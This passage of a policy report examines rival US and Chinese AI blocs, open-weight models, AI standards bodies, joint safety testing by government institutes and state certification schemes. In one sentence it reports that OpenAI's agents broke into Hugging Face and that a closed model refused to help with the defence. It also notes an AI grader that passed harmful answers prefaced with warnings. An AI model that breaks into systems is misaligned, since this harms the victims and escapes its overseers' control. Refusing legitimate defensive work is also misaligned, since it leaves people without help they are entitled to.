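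Two government projects illustrate the contrast between chips and models. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on 3,000 Huawei chips. The week before, the American government had warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break its export rules. Malaysia withdrew the announcement within about a day and described the project as private. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, had used American models for earlier versions of its South-East Asian language model. In November 2025, it released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, and no comparable dispute followed.

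The best open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that on 3 December 2026 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The gap depends on the task, and in October the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity. A three-month delay hardly matters for answering taxpayers' questions, so in the lock-in model an open-weight system loses little value, *v*, in exchange for its lower switching cost. Kendra Schaefer wrote in DigiChina in July that China's opportunity to create dependence was greatest while there were no cheap, open American alternatives. This part of her argument is now weaker because Ergo is such an alternative,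 though it is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What the American exports programme offers and forbids

The United States is trying to build a sphere through its companies. In Executive Order 14320, President Trump told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer packages of hardware and cloud, data, models, security, and applications, though buyers need not take all five layers.

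The conditions reach into most of the package:

- At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. A proposal that falls short can still succeed if officials decide it serves the national interest.
- Members, subcontractors and local partners may not have their headquarters in a "country of concern", a category in US law that includes China, or be under majority ownership from one.
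- Americans must own at least 51 percent of any closed model. An American company may also adapt and support a foreign open-weight model, but never a Chinese one.
- A foreign company may supply the main hardware or the model only in exceptional cases, and only for a package sold in its own country.

The hardware condition may be harder to meet than it looks, because factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. The exception for foreign companies partly accommodates countries that want a national supplier. A French developer, for example, could provide the model in a package for France but not in one for Merova.

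These conditions apply to the seller's package and don't stop the buyer from using Chinese systems elsewhere in its government. Merova could buy an American package for its tax office and run Kimi on another server. The rule on local partners is more restrictive. A company with a Chinese majority owner cannot take part, so if one runs Merova's only data centre, Merova has to find or build another.

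A successful group gets introductions to foreign governments, faster review of its export licences, and referrals to federal lenders, but the U.S. Department of Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. The department had received 78 applications by July, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). It named the first 33 groups on 16 November and now calls the scheme the American SI Exports Program, for "Super Intelligence", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Only 19 companies lead the 33 groups, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026).

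The programme has been slow. The department aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, but announced its first choices four and a half months after applications closed. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) had already reported delays and confusion in March. On 30 November, a simpler route opened for companies pursuing a particular deal, which need to supply only the layers the customer wants.

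It is also unclear how much the programme will add. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the administration to use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 groups, already supports government work in more than 30 countries. If it signs a contract in another country, the programme may have had little to do with it. Blablová's concern that WAICO might only relabel existing Chinese projects applies to the American programme too.

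### What Pax Silica adds

Pax Silica brings together governments, while the exports programme works through companies. Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists 25 signatories by August 2026. The signatories are now 26 states and the European Union.

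| Document | Signatories | What it offers | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 26 states and the EU | Cooperation on minerals, chips, energy, networks and models | Nothing directly; it favours fewer "excessive dependencies" |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Joint research, investment, wider access to computing power | Nothing; it supports light regulation |
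| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Five working groups on protecting technology | No trade restrictions for now |

The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers almost every layer of the AI stack, from refining minerals to applications. Its signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack", but they don't define a trusted partner or promise a specific amount of access. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is closer to a plan for a shared sphere, because its signatories agree to explore exporting their AI systems jointly to other countries. It endorses both open and closed models.

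In August, the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The San Francisco Declaration aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed it, as Combs (2026) reports in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. If the working groups described in Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) agree on common export controls, a country's choice of chips will depend more on which group of countries it belongs to.

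In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms of the initiative: it is nonbinding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. He still defends it as the best grouping available. Critics of WAICO similarly complain that it is vague and has a dominant sponsor. But several Pax Silica members make things the others need. Japan supplies chipmaking materials, South Korea memory chips and the Netherlands the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the United States also depends on its partners. WAICO's other members depend much more on China than China depends on most of them.

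### States on both sides

Kazakhstan is the only one of WAICO's 37 identified signatories that has also signed the Pax Silica Declaration. The 38th signatory, which has not been identified, could raise the number to two at most. If states had signed at random, about five would have signed both (37 × 26 ÷ 197 = 4.9).

Only one of the 26 Pax Silica states has signed the WAICO agreement. OECD membership accounts for much of this small overlap, as it does for the one between WAICO and GPAI. Sixteen of the 26 belong to the OECD, and no OECD member has signed. Among states outside the OECD, one of the ten in Pax Silica signed, compared with 36 of the other 149 (24 percent). If the ten had been as likely to sign as the 149, there would still have been about a one in four chance that at most one of them signed. The difference is consistent with some pressure to choose a side, but it could easily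 be due to chance.

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica mostly for industrial reasons. It wants to process its own minerals, make components for batteries and chips, and build data centres instead of exporting raw materials, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Neither side has punished it for joining both. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did most other Pax Silica members. Staying in both could become harder if Washington makes access to advanced chips conditional on keeping Chinese equipment out of the same data centre.

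Such a condition would resemble Belfield's proposed chip ban for states without certified AI regulation. A government could also use control over chips to hold a technological sphere together. This approach works less well for China, because its best export is an AI model that anyone can copy.

### What happened to buyers of Huawei's network equipment

Mobile networks offer the best evidence of what happens when a sponsor's rival asks buyers to stop using the sponsor's technology. Huawei sold cheap, good equipment for 4G and then 5G networks. From 2018, the United States pressed its allies to exclude the company on security grounds.

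Many operators stayed with Chinese suppliers at first. Strand Consult, a Danish telecoms consultancy, estimated in 2022 that Chinese companies had supplied 59 percent of the equipment in Germany's 5G radio network, slightly more than the 57 percent in its 4G network. Years of public warnings had not reduced the share. One reason was that early 5G equipment worked together with the 4G equipment already on the mast, so an operator that changed supplier for 5G often had to replace its 4G equipment as well.

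Governments then ordered some operators to leave, and the costs became visible:

| Country | Decision | Cost or time needed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Remove Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027 | Up to £2 billion and a delay of two to three years, by the government's 2020 estimate |
| United States | Pay small operators to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment | $4.98 billion, of which Congress at first provided $1.9 billion |
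| Germany | Remove Chinese parts from the core of 5G networks by the end of 2026, and Chinese management software from the rest by the end of 2029 | Five and a half years from the 2024 agreement |

The American case is the strongest evidence of lock-in. The government wanted small operators to remove the equipment and had promised to pay, yet many kept it running for years until Congress provided another $3 billion in December 2024. Britain and Germany set long deadlines, which lowered the cost of switching because operators replace much of their equipment every few years anyway. Lock-in delayed all three governments but did not stop them. All three are rich, and switching would be harder for a country that had borrowed from a Chinese state bank to buy the equipment.

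China added to the cost of leaving. After Sweden banned Huawei in 2020, Sweden's Ericsson won about 2 percent of a large China Mobile contract, compared with about 11 percent the year before. In the lock-in model, this is a rise in *c* unrelated to the technology, and open weights would not remove it. A government could replace Qwen with an American model for almost nothing and still lose exports to China.

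Whether buyers changed their policies depended on their political systems. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) examined transfers of Huawei technology from 2000 to 2017, mostly before 5G. In autocracies, the transfers were followed by more digital repression, such as surveillance, internet shutdowns and the blocking of websites. The study found no such effect in democracies. Governments that already wanted to control information seem to have gained better tools for it, while courts and parliaments elsewhere seem to have limited what officials could do with the same equipment. The study can't fully rule out that autocrats who were planning a crackdown asked for the equipment, but in that case too the buyer's own politics mattered more than the seller's.

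The parallel with AI is strongest for chips and data centres, which are physical, expensive and slow to replace. It is weakest for model weights, because a user of an open-weight model can, roughly speaking, keep a free copy and ask another company to maintain it. A network operator could not do this with Huawei's equipment.

### Whether deployment brings influence, money or neither

Schaefer and Blablová both expect China's influence to spread through its technology more than through declarations. Schaefer calls WAICO a pathway for moving developing countries onto Chinese systems, but she wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before concluding that it was working. Nine more have signed since the July ceremony, none of them an OECD member. Shinan Hao, quoted by Eco-Business, argues that China's AI work abroad could extend the model of the Belt and Road Initiative, which brought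 Chinese ports and railways, particularly if open-source cooperation requires new infrastructure. That would be the more plausible route to dependence, because it involves the layers of technology that are expensive to replace.

Norms could also spread through the models. A Chinese model follows Chinese rules on political content, and a ministry that uses it to answer citizens may pass on those limits without noticing. But users can retrain open-weight models. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Taiwan is going further and building a model on its own government data and languages, as Johanna Costigan notes in DigiChina. Both options take engineers and money, which many of WAICO's members lack.

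Alicia García Herrero objects that freely copied weights earn their developers little. In the CEIAS collection, she describes fierce competition that keeps squeezing Chinese companies' margins, and investors who sell the companies' shares even as their models improve. Graylin and colleagues report figures that partly support her. General text services earn Chinese laboratories little at home, and a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. Foreign users evidently pay mainly to have the laboratory run the model for them, which is the part of the business a local cloud company could take over.

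The strategy could survive low profits if the state is willing to bear the losses. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and according to Graylin its valuation is based on the assumption of government support. The sphere would then resemble the computing service that one host funds to gain goodwill and customers, and it would last as long as Beijing thought the influence was worth the money. Laboratories without state support have a reason to close their best models and charge for them, which would give them a stronger hold on each user but probably fewer users.

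Others see little reason to worry about dependence. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin, describes China's aim as helping others to build, own and deploy AI, and a country that owns its copy is hard to threaten. Hao thinks South-East Asian countries can gain from competition between the two sides instead of relying on one. An incident in July supports the idea that the technology crosses political lines easily. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company's closed model refused to help with the defence, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

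The lock-in model suggests that these views conflict less than they appear to, because they mostly concern different layers. Model weights do create little dependence, and China has so far exported a great many of them. The concern about deployment is strongest for data centres, cloud contracts and loans, of which China has so far exported much less outside telecoms.

Singapore is the clearest case of a country adopting a foreign model without aligning politically with the country that supplied it. A month after its national programme released a model based on Qwen, its government helped to found Pax Silica, and a year later it signed the San Francisco Declaration. It could do this because its own engineers had adapted the model and could adapt a different one. Merova's digital ministry has only forty staff and would probably ask the supplier to do that work, which would make it dependent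 on the supplier even though the weights were free.

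## How common AI standards are written and adopted

Merova could switch suppliers more cheaply if a rival's system read the same files and passed the same tests as the one Merova already had. Common standards can make this possible. They come in four kinds, and a mismatch costs much more in some kinds than in others.

| Kind | AI example | What it settles | Cost of having two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
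| Terms | ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology | What the words in a contract or law mean | Misunderstandings |
| Interfaces | Model Context Protocol | How a model requests data and tools from other software | Systems need a converter or cannot work together |
| Tests | ISO/IEC TS 4213, on machine-learning classification | How to measure whether a model sorts things correctly | Scores that nobody can compare |
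| Management processes | ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation supervises its AI work | More paperwork and a second audit |

The three numbered standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a network of 173 national standards bodies, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Their joint AI committee, SC 42, had published 34 standards by 2025 and was working on another 41, according to Digital Watch's *International Organization for Standardization*. The Model Context Protocol instead came from the AI company Anthropic, which published it in November 2024. Its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it within months.

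### ISO/IEC 42001, from draft to use

An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 sets a policy and objectives for its AI, assesses the risks, puts controls in place, checks whether they work and corrects what fails. The standard deals with the organisation as a whole, not the details of particular AI applications (ISO, 2023). A company can therefore comply with it and still sell a model that performs badly in Merova's language.

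| Step | Rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the committee's voting members agree, and at least five promise to take part | SC 42, created in 2017, took on the project |
| Committee drafts | Experts seek consensus | A full draft was ready by late 2022 |
| National vote on the draft | Two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against | British public comments closed on 2 January 2023 |
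| Vote on the final draft | The same thresholds | ISO released the text on 22 September 2023 |
| Publication | None | 18 December 2023 |

Each country on the committee has one vote. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes submitted without a technical reason. Sixty-three countries belonged to the committee by the end of 2023, more than a third of them developing countries, according to *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) by ANSI, the American standards body. ANSI runs the committee's secretariat, which gives it influence over the work but no extra vote.

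National bodies then decide whether to adopt the text as their own. Australia and China did so in 2024. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* records that the European consultation opened only in November 2025, and the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2026), published its version the following May. National adoption does not show how many organisations use the standard, but some large ones do, including Amazon's cloud division, which obtained a certificate in 2024, and Anthropic, which obtained one in January 2025. Japan's economy ministry, METI, expects the standard to make international AI transactions easier by giving buyers and sellers a common understanding.

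### How a voluntary standard gains force

ISO standards are voluntary, but a public buyer can require one in tenders, as Merova's finance ministry did with the organisation's certificate. A legislature can also give legal advantages to those who follow a standard. A company's own specification can become the common one if enough others build on it, as Anthropic's protocol did.

Trade rules give international standards an advantage over national ones. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a regulation with a legitimate aim follows such a standard, the WTO presumes that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily, so a government that departs from the standard has more to justify.

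WAICO's members might want the same protection for a WAICO standard. Under the agreement, an international standards body has to be open to the relevant bodies of all WTO members. In 2012, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that an agreement on protecting dolphins from tuna fishing did not meet this requirement, because new parties could join only by invitation and the existing parties had to agree on each one. WAICO is open to every state, but its Council approves each application. A WAICO standard would have a stronger legal claim to the protection if the Council routinely admitted applicants.

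### The EU's late standards

The EU's AI Act gives European standards a particularly strong legal effect. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard. Once they publish it, the Commission checks that it reflects the law and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. It is then a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a company that follows it meets the matching legal requirements. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its approach meets those requirements.

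The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, sets out most of what happened next.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the second |
| October 2025 | They adopt a faster procedure |
| May 2026 | The EU postpones its rules on high-risk AI, partly because the standards are late |
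| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first harmonised standard, EN 18286 on quality management |
| December 2027 | The rules take effect for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | They take effect for AI built into regulated products |

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, blames the complexity of the task, limited resources and the need for agreement within one of the largest European standards committees in memory. Some of the law's requirements also had no equivalent in existing international work. The hundreds of experts on the committee argued over working methods and who could take part.

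The faster procedure lets CEN and CENELEC skip the final vote if the national consultation goes well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will address comments from that consultation in the next version of the standard. A company might therefore spend money to comply with a first version that the committee already plans to change.

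At the end of 2026, the Commission's request covers ten subjects, and only quality management has a harmonised standard. A company that sells hiring software can rely on EN 18286 for that part of the law, but it still has to work out what would satisfy an inspector on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several other standards are not due until April 2027, about eight months before the hiring rules apply, and that the Commission is preparing interim guidance in case they are delayed again. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. It recommends a code of practice instead, but following the code does not bring the same legal presumption of compliance.

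Two reforms now under discussion may be hard to combine. In October the Commission proposed a faster system that would also give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness (*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026). On 27 November the European Ombudsman called for more openness, after a complaint about the committee's transparency and mix of experts (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Wider participation would make the standards more legitimate, but it was also one of the reasons they were late.

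### What joint tests reveal about common measurement

Test standards have a more basic problem, because two competent teams can test the same model and get different scores. The best evidence comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing institutes founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

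| Results published | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge |
| June 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Harmful requests of five kinds |
| July 2025 | Four unnamed models working as agents | 9, for fraud and data leaks | Fraud, data leaks, hacking challenges |

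The first exercise compared teams most directly, because institutes in Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States gave the same model the same questions. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores each institute recorded, out of 100.

| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
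| Mathematics, first result | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 1.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 9.4 |

The gap in mathematics scores came mostly from unintended technical differences. The teams set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different code to extract the final number, which they discovered by sharing their code and reading the transcripts together. The gap in reading scores arose because the American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic ones. The American team came closer to measuring the best the model could do, while the others measured what a less careful user would get. A common standard has to specify which of these to measure.

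The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human reviewers judged 85 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, though English results were worse on privacy. An AI model also graded the responses, and it disagreed with the human reviewers on 19 percent of the Japanese ones. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

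The right answer to a test prompt can depend on local law and culture. One prompt concerned copying "The Waste Land", by T. S. Eliot. The Canadian reviewers who handled Cantonese pointed out that his copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a request that might be unlawful elsewhere was harmless there. A word-for-word translation of such a test would use the same prompts everywhere but would not measure the same thing.

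Agents were harder to assess. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model handled 46 percent of the fraud and data-leak tasks safely on average, and the other 23 percent. With 156 tasks in each language, a score of 46 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, so small differences between languages could be due to chance. The two AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of the tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

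In the hacking challenges, the choice of test affected the success rate far more than the agent's instructions or tools did. On the easier of the two tests, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks, solving them in some of its ten attempts and failing in others, so a single attempt would not have reliably shown whether an agent could do those tasks. Five attempts reduced the uncertainty, and another five reduced it only slightly more.

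The network produced its first common guidance twenty months after its first joint test. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says teams should always score answers in the same way, but may vary the instructions to find the best a model can do. This directly addresses the gap in reading scores. The guidance covers only automated tests of models and excludes agents, attempts to break safeguards and the interpretation of results. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

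The guidance draws heavily on a draft from the American standards agency NIST. NIST (2026) said in February that its AI centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". The United States rejects global governance of AI but is helping to write the methods that other governments' testers will use. China does not belong to the network. Kenya is the only member that has also signed the WAICO agreement. It wrote ten of the fraud tasks and reviewed the Kiswahili results. If WAICO wanted to use the network's methods, Kenya could supply people who have already worked with them.

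### China's agents initiative and WAICO's choices

China's Cyberspace Administration released an initiative on the global governance of AI agents around the time of the July 2026 Shanghai conference. Johanna Costigan, writing in a DigiChina forum, notes that the initiative has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". In the same DigiChina forum, Samm Sacks describes a debate at the conference about whether agents from different countries could work together and which technical standards should apply when they do.

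Countries can differ more easily on some kinds of standard than on others. Two countries can supervise companies differently and still trade. But if a Merovan AI customs agent and a Chinese AI shipping agent identify themselves in incompatible ways, the shipment waits until a person sorts it out. An initiative that respects different models of governance would still need a single interface, or a reliable converter between interfaces.

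WAICO's founding agreement allows it to align technical standards. SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, lists three work priorities for WAICO, but none of them mentions standards. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". WAICO could write its own standards, adopt existing ones or coordinate its members' votes in other bodies.

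WAICO would be slow to write common AI standards. The EU needed more than three years and hundreds of experts to produce one harmonised standard, and WAICO does not yet have a working secretariat. It could usefully take on the smaller task of writing tests for languages that existing tests cover badly. Vij and colleagues found that literal translation was not enough for this, and WAICO's members could supply native speakers.

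Adopting ISO standards would be much cheaper. Merova's standards body can already adopt ISO/IEC 42001 without WAICO's help. The text costs only 225 Swiss francs, but a small ministry may have no one to translate it, explain it and write it into tenders. An agency could pay for that work.

Countries voting as a bloc in ISO could stop a standard more easily than they could pass one. Suppose all 63 countries on the AI committee were full participants and voted for or against a draft. Sixteen votes against, just over a quarter, would defeat it, while passing it would take 48 votes in favour. WAICO's 38 signatories would fall ten short even if all of them sat on the committee and agreed. Their governments might not control the votes either, because national standards bodies cast them, often after consulting companies.

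The ITU is a more natural place for governments to coordinate, because its members are states. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that Chinese companies were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, and that African countries often adopt ITU standards as policy. WAICO will therefore most likely adopt existing standards for terms and management, and prepare common positions for the ITU. A working group of engineers with a published draft would be the first good evidence that WAICO intends to write its own standards.

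### How often standards diverge

In general, the record points more towards convergence than towards the commonly feared split between incompatible Chinese and Western standards. By their own counts, roughly three-quarters of CENELEC's standards come from the IEC, and about a third of CEN's are identical to ISO's. Many of CEN's other standards cover subjects on which ISO has none, so its lower figure does not mean that the rest conflict with ISO. China's 2021 standardisation plan set a target of converting more than 85 percent of international standards into national ones by 2025. The Chinese version of ISO/IEC 42001 is identical to the original.

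These percentages count a minor standard for screws the same as one that controls access to a market, so the exceptions may be more informative. In 2003, China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. It suspended the rule in 2004 after American objections, and ISO's members rejected the standard in 2006. China had more success with its third-generation mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, which the ITU accepted as one of several. China Mobile built a huge network on it, but hardly any foreign operators adopted it. Chinese companies later helped write the common standards for 4G and 5G.

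The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 but also wrote their own, EN 18286, because the EU's AI Act has requirements that ISO/IEC 42001 was not written to meet. A company that sells in Europe and Asia may need to meet both standards, which adds cost but does not stop its software from working in either place.

The risk of a damaging split in standards is greatest for interfaces between agents, because governments have security reasons to want their own. So far, however, companies have moved toward shared interfaces. Alibaba and Tencent began supporting Anthropic's protocol in 2025, although Anthropic does not offer its models in China. A government that wanted a rival interface would have to persuade its own companies to rebuild software that already works with everyone else's.

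## How certification works and whether states comply

A common standard helps Merova's finance ministry only if the ministry can tell which suppliers meet it. The ministry has nobody to send to inspect a software company abroad, so it asks for a certificate. The certificate is only as reliable as the checks behind it, which several organisations divide between them.

### From a written standard to an accepted certificate

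The table follows a management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 from the committee that writes it to the foreign buyer who relies on it.

| Link | What happens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A committee writes requirements that an auditor can check | The committee leaves out the risk that matters most |
| Accreditation | A national body checks that audit firms are competent | It approves a weak firm |
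| Audit | The firm reads records, interviews staff and looks at samples | The company hides a problem, or the auditor misses it |
| Certificate | The firm certifies a defined part of the company's work, usually for three years | Buyers assume that it covers more |
| Surveillance | The auditor returns about once a year | The company changes its product between visits |
| Withdrawal | The firm suspends or cancels the certificate | It hesitates because it would lose a client |
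| Mutual recognition | Other countries accept the certificate | Companies choose the most lenient country |

A company usually pays its own auditor, so a strict audit firm may lose business to a more lenient one. Accreditation exists partly to limit this. For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for audit firms, and Digital Watch describes it as a companion to ISO/IEC 42001.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to organise accreditation. The Forest Stewardship Council's wood label has more than forty certifiers, all overseen by one accreditation body. A scheme for animal-feed additives has several accreditation bodies. A mistake by a single accreditation body can affect every certificate, but when there are several bodies, a weak certifier can seek out the most lenient one.

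Audits can miss fraud for years. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while it held a European quality certificate. Its German auditor, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) warn of two common failures. A company may display the certificate without following the scheme's rules, as the implant maker did. Or companies may follow the rules and the scheme may still not achieve its purpose. Better auditors can help with the first problem, but the second needs a better standard.

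### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify states. Each state's regulator would oversee the companies on its territory. Two of the twelve authors worked at Microsoft, a company the scheme would regulate.

To qualify for certification, a state would have to put the common minimum rules into law and show that its regulator could enforce them. Trager and colleagues outline three licences that those rules might require. The first is for training and releasing any model that takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ operations. The second is for the companies that train such models, and the third is for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to turn away unlicensed developers.

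Members would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also stop selling those states advanced chips. Belfield suggests the chip controls might start with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity, then add random audits to check where the chips are.

A practical advantage of certifying states, rather than inspecting companies from abroad, is that leading laboratories would show their secrets only to their own government's regulator. A state without the staff for this work could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself.

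Trager and colleagues also suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, each member would prefer that others bear the cost of punishing a state that breaks the rules. Under this condition, a member that kept buying from an uncertified state would risk losing its own certification.

#### An exporter that complies and one that refuses

Suppose two countries, Corvia and Tessen, each sell $500 million of AI services a year to members of the organisation and $200 million to other countries. A fifth of sales is profit. Meeting the standard would cost each country $30 million a year, mostly for tests and a regulator.

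Corvia passes the law in January, opens its regulator's office in April and receives its certificate in December. It keeps selling everywhere and earns $140 million a year, less the $30 million. Tessen refuses, and its earnings depend on how strictly members apply the ban.

| Share of Tessen's sales that members block | Corvia's yearly profit | Tessen's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | $110 million | $40 million |
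| Half | $110 million | $90 million |
| A fifth | $110 million | $120 million |

Tessen loses money by refusing to comply as long as members block more than 30 percent of what it sells them. If they block less than that, Corvia is worse off for having complied.

Suppose one member, which buys $300 million of each country's services, leaves the organisation. The remaining members buy $200 million from each. If they block 70 percent of uncertified sales, a country without a certificate loses $28 million in profit but saves $30 million in costs, so Corvia has a reason to give up its certificate too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a few important markets could set off a chain reaction like this.

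The ban would also be hard to apply to software. An app from Corvia might contain an open-weight model from Tessen, and a customs officer could not see it. If Merova's tax service ran on Tessen's model, Merova would have to replace the model or risk losing its own certificate.

A country that sells mainly at home has less to lose from a ban. If Tessen sold members only $100 million of services, a complete ban would cost it $20 million, less than the cost of complying. The United States and China have very large home markets, so a ban would put less pressure on them than on a small exporter.

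The great powers might not agree to the scheme. Trager and colleagues point out that these powers shared an interest in safe aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI differ more. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, and perhaps starting with a small group of states. Members would also have to defend the ban under WTO rules, which allow some restrictions for safety but not arbitrary discrimination between countries.

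### Aviation: audits backed by access to a market

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has run mandatory audits of states' safety oversight since 1999. Auditors work through several hundred questions about a country's aviation laws, inspectors, licences and accident investigations. A state's score is the percentage of satisfactory answers. In the early 2020s the world average was a little below 70 percent, although ICAO had aimed for every state to reach 75 percent by 2022.

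ICAO does not punish states for low scores, but other governments can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign aviation authorities against ICAO standards since 1992. Airlines from a country in Category 2, the failing grade, can usually keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones.

| Country | Moved to Category 2 | Returned to Category 1 | Time taken |
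|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | January 2008 | April 2014 | Over 6 years |
| India | January 2014 | April 2015 | 14 months |
| Thailand | December 2015 | April 2025 | Over 9 years |
| Mexico | May 2021 | September 2023 | 28 months |

All four countries eventually met the standard, but some took much longer than others. India and Mexico had airlines with valuable American routes. Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States a few weeks before the downgrade, so Thailand had less to gain from a quick recovery. Four well-known cases can't establish why the times differed, though they fit the example of Tessen.

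Separate assessments of the same state can also differ. ICAO lifted its safety warning about Thailand in October 2017, about seven and a half years before the FAA restored the country's higher rating. Likewise, the largest customer of a state certified by an AI organisation might want to make its own assessment. Trager and colleagues accept that such national checks could make the certificate less valuable.

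Like the United States, China ties recognition to ICAO's standards. Its law accepts foreign pilots' licences only if the issuing country's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum. China therefore already applies in aviation a principle that an AI certification scheme would need.

It is harder to measure how many lives the audits have saved, because countries with high scores also tend to be richer and have newer aircraft. They would probably have fewer accidents anyway.

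### Finance: what a public warning costs

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It evaluates states and names those with serious weaknesses. States on its grey list have agreed to fix the problems under closer monitoring. States that have not done enough go on its black list.

In a FATF evaluation, a team of about five experts spends roughly ten working days in the country, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026). At least 27 weeks pass before FATF members discuss the report, and they have the final say on its wording. FATF updates its lists three times a year.

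The grey list does not restrict any transaction, but foreign banks may respond to it by checking payments more closely or closing accounts. Two studies estimate how much less money enters a listed country, as a percentage of its quarterly GDP.

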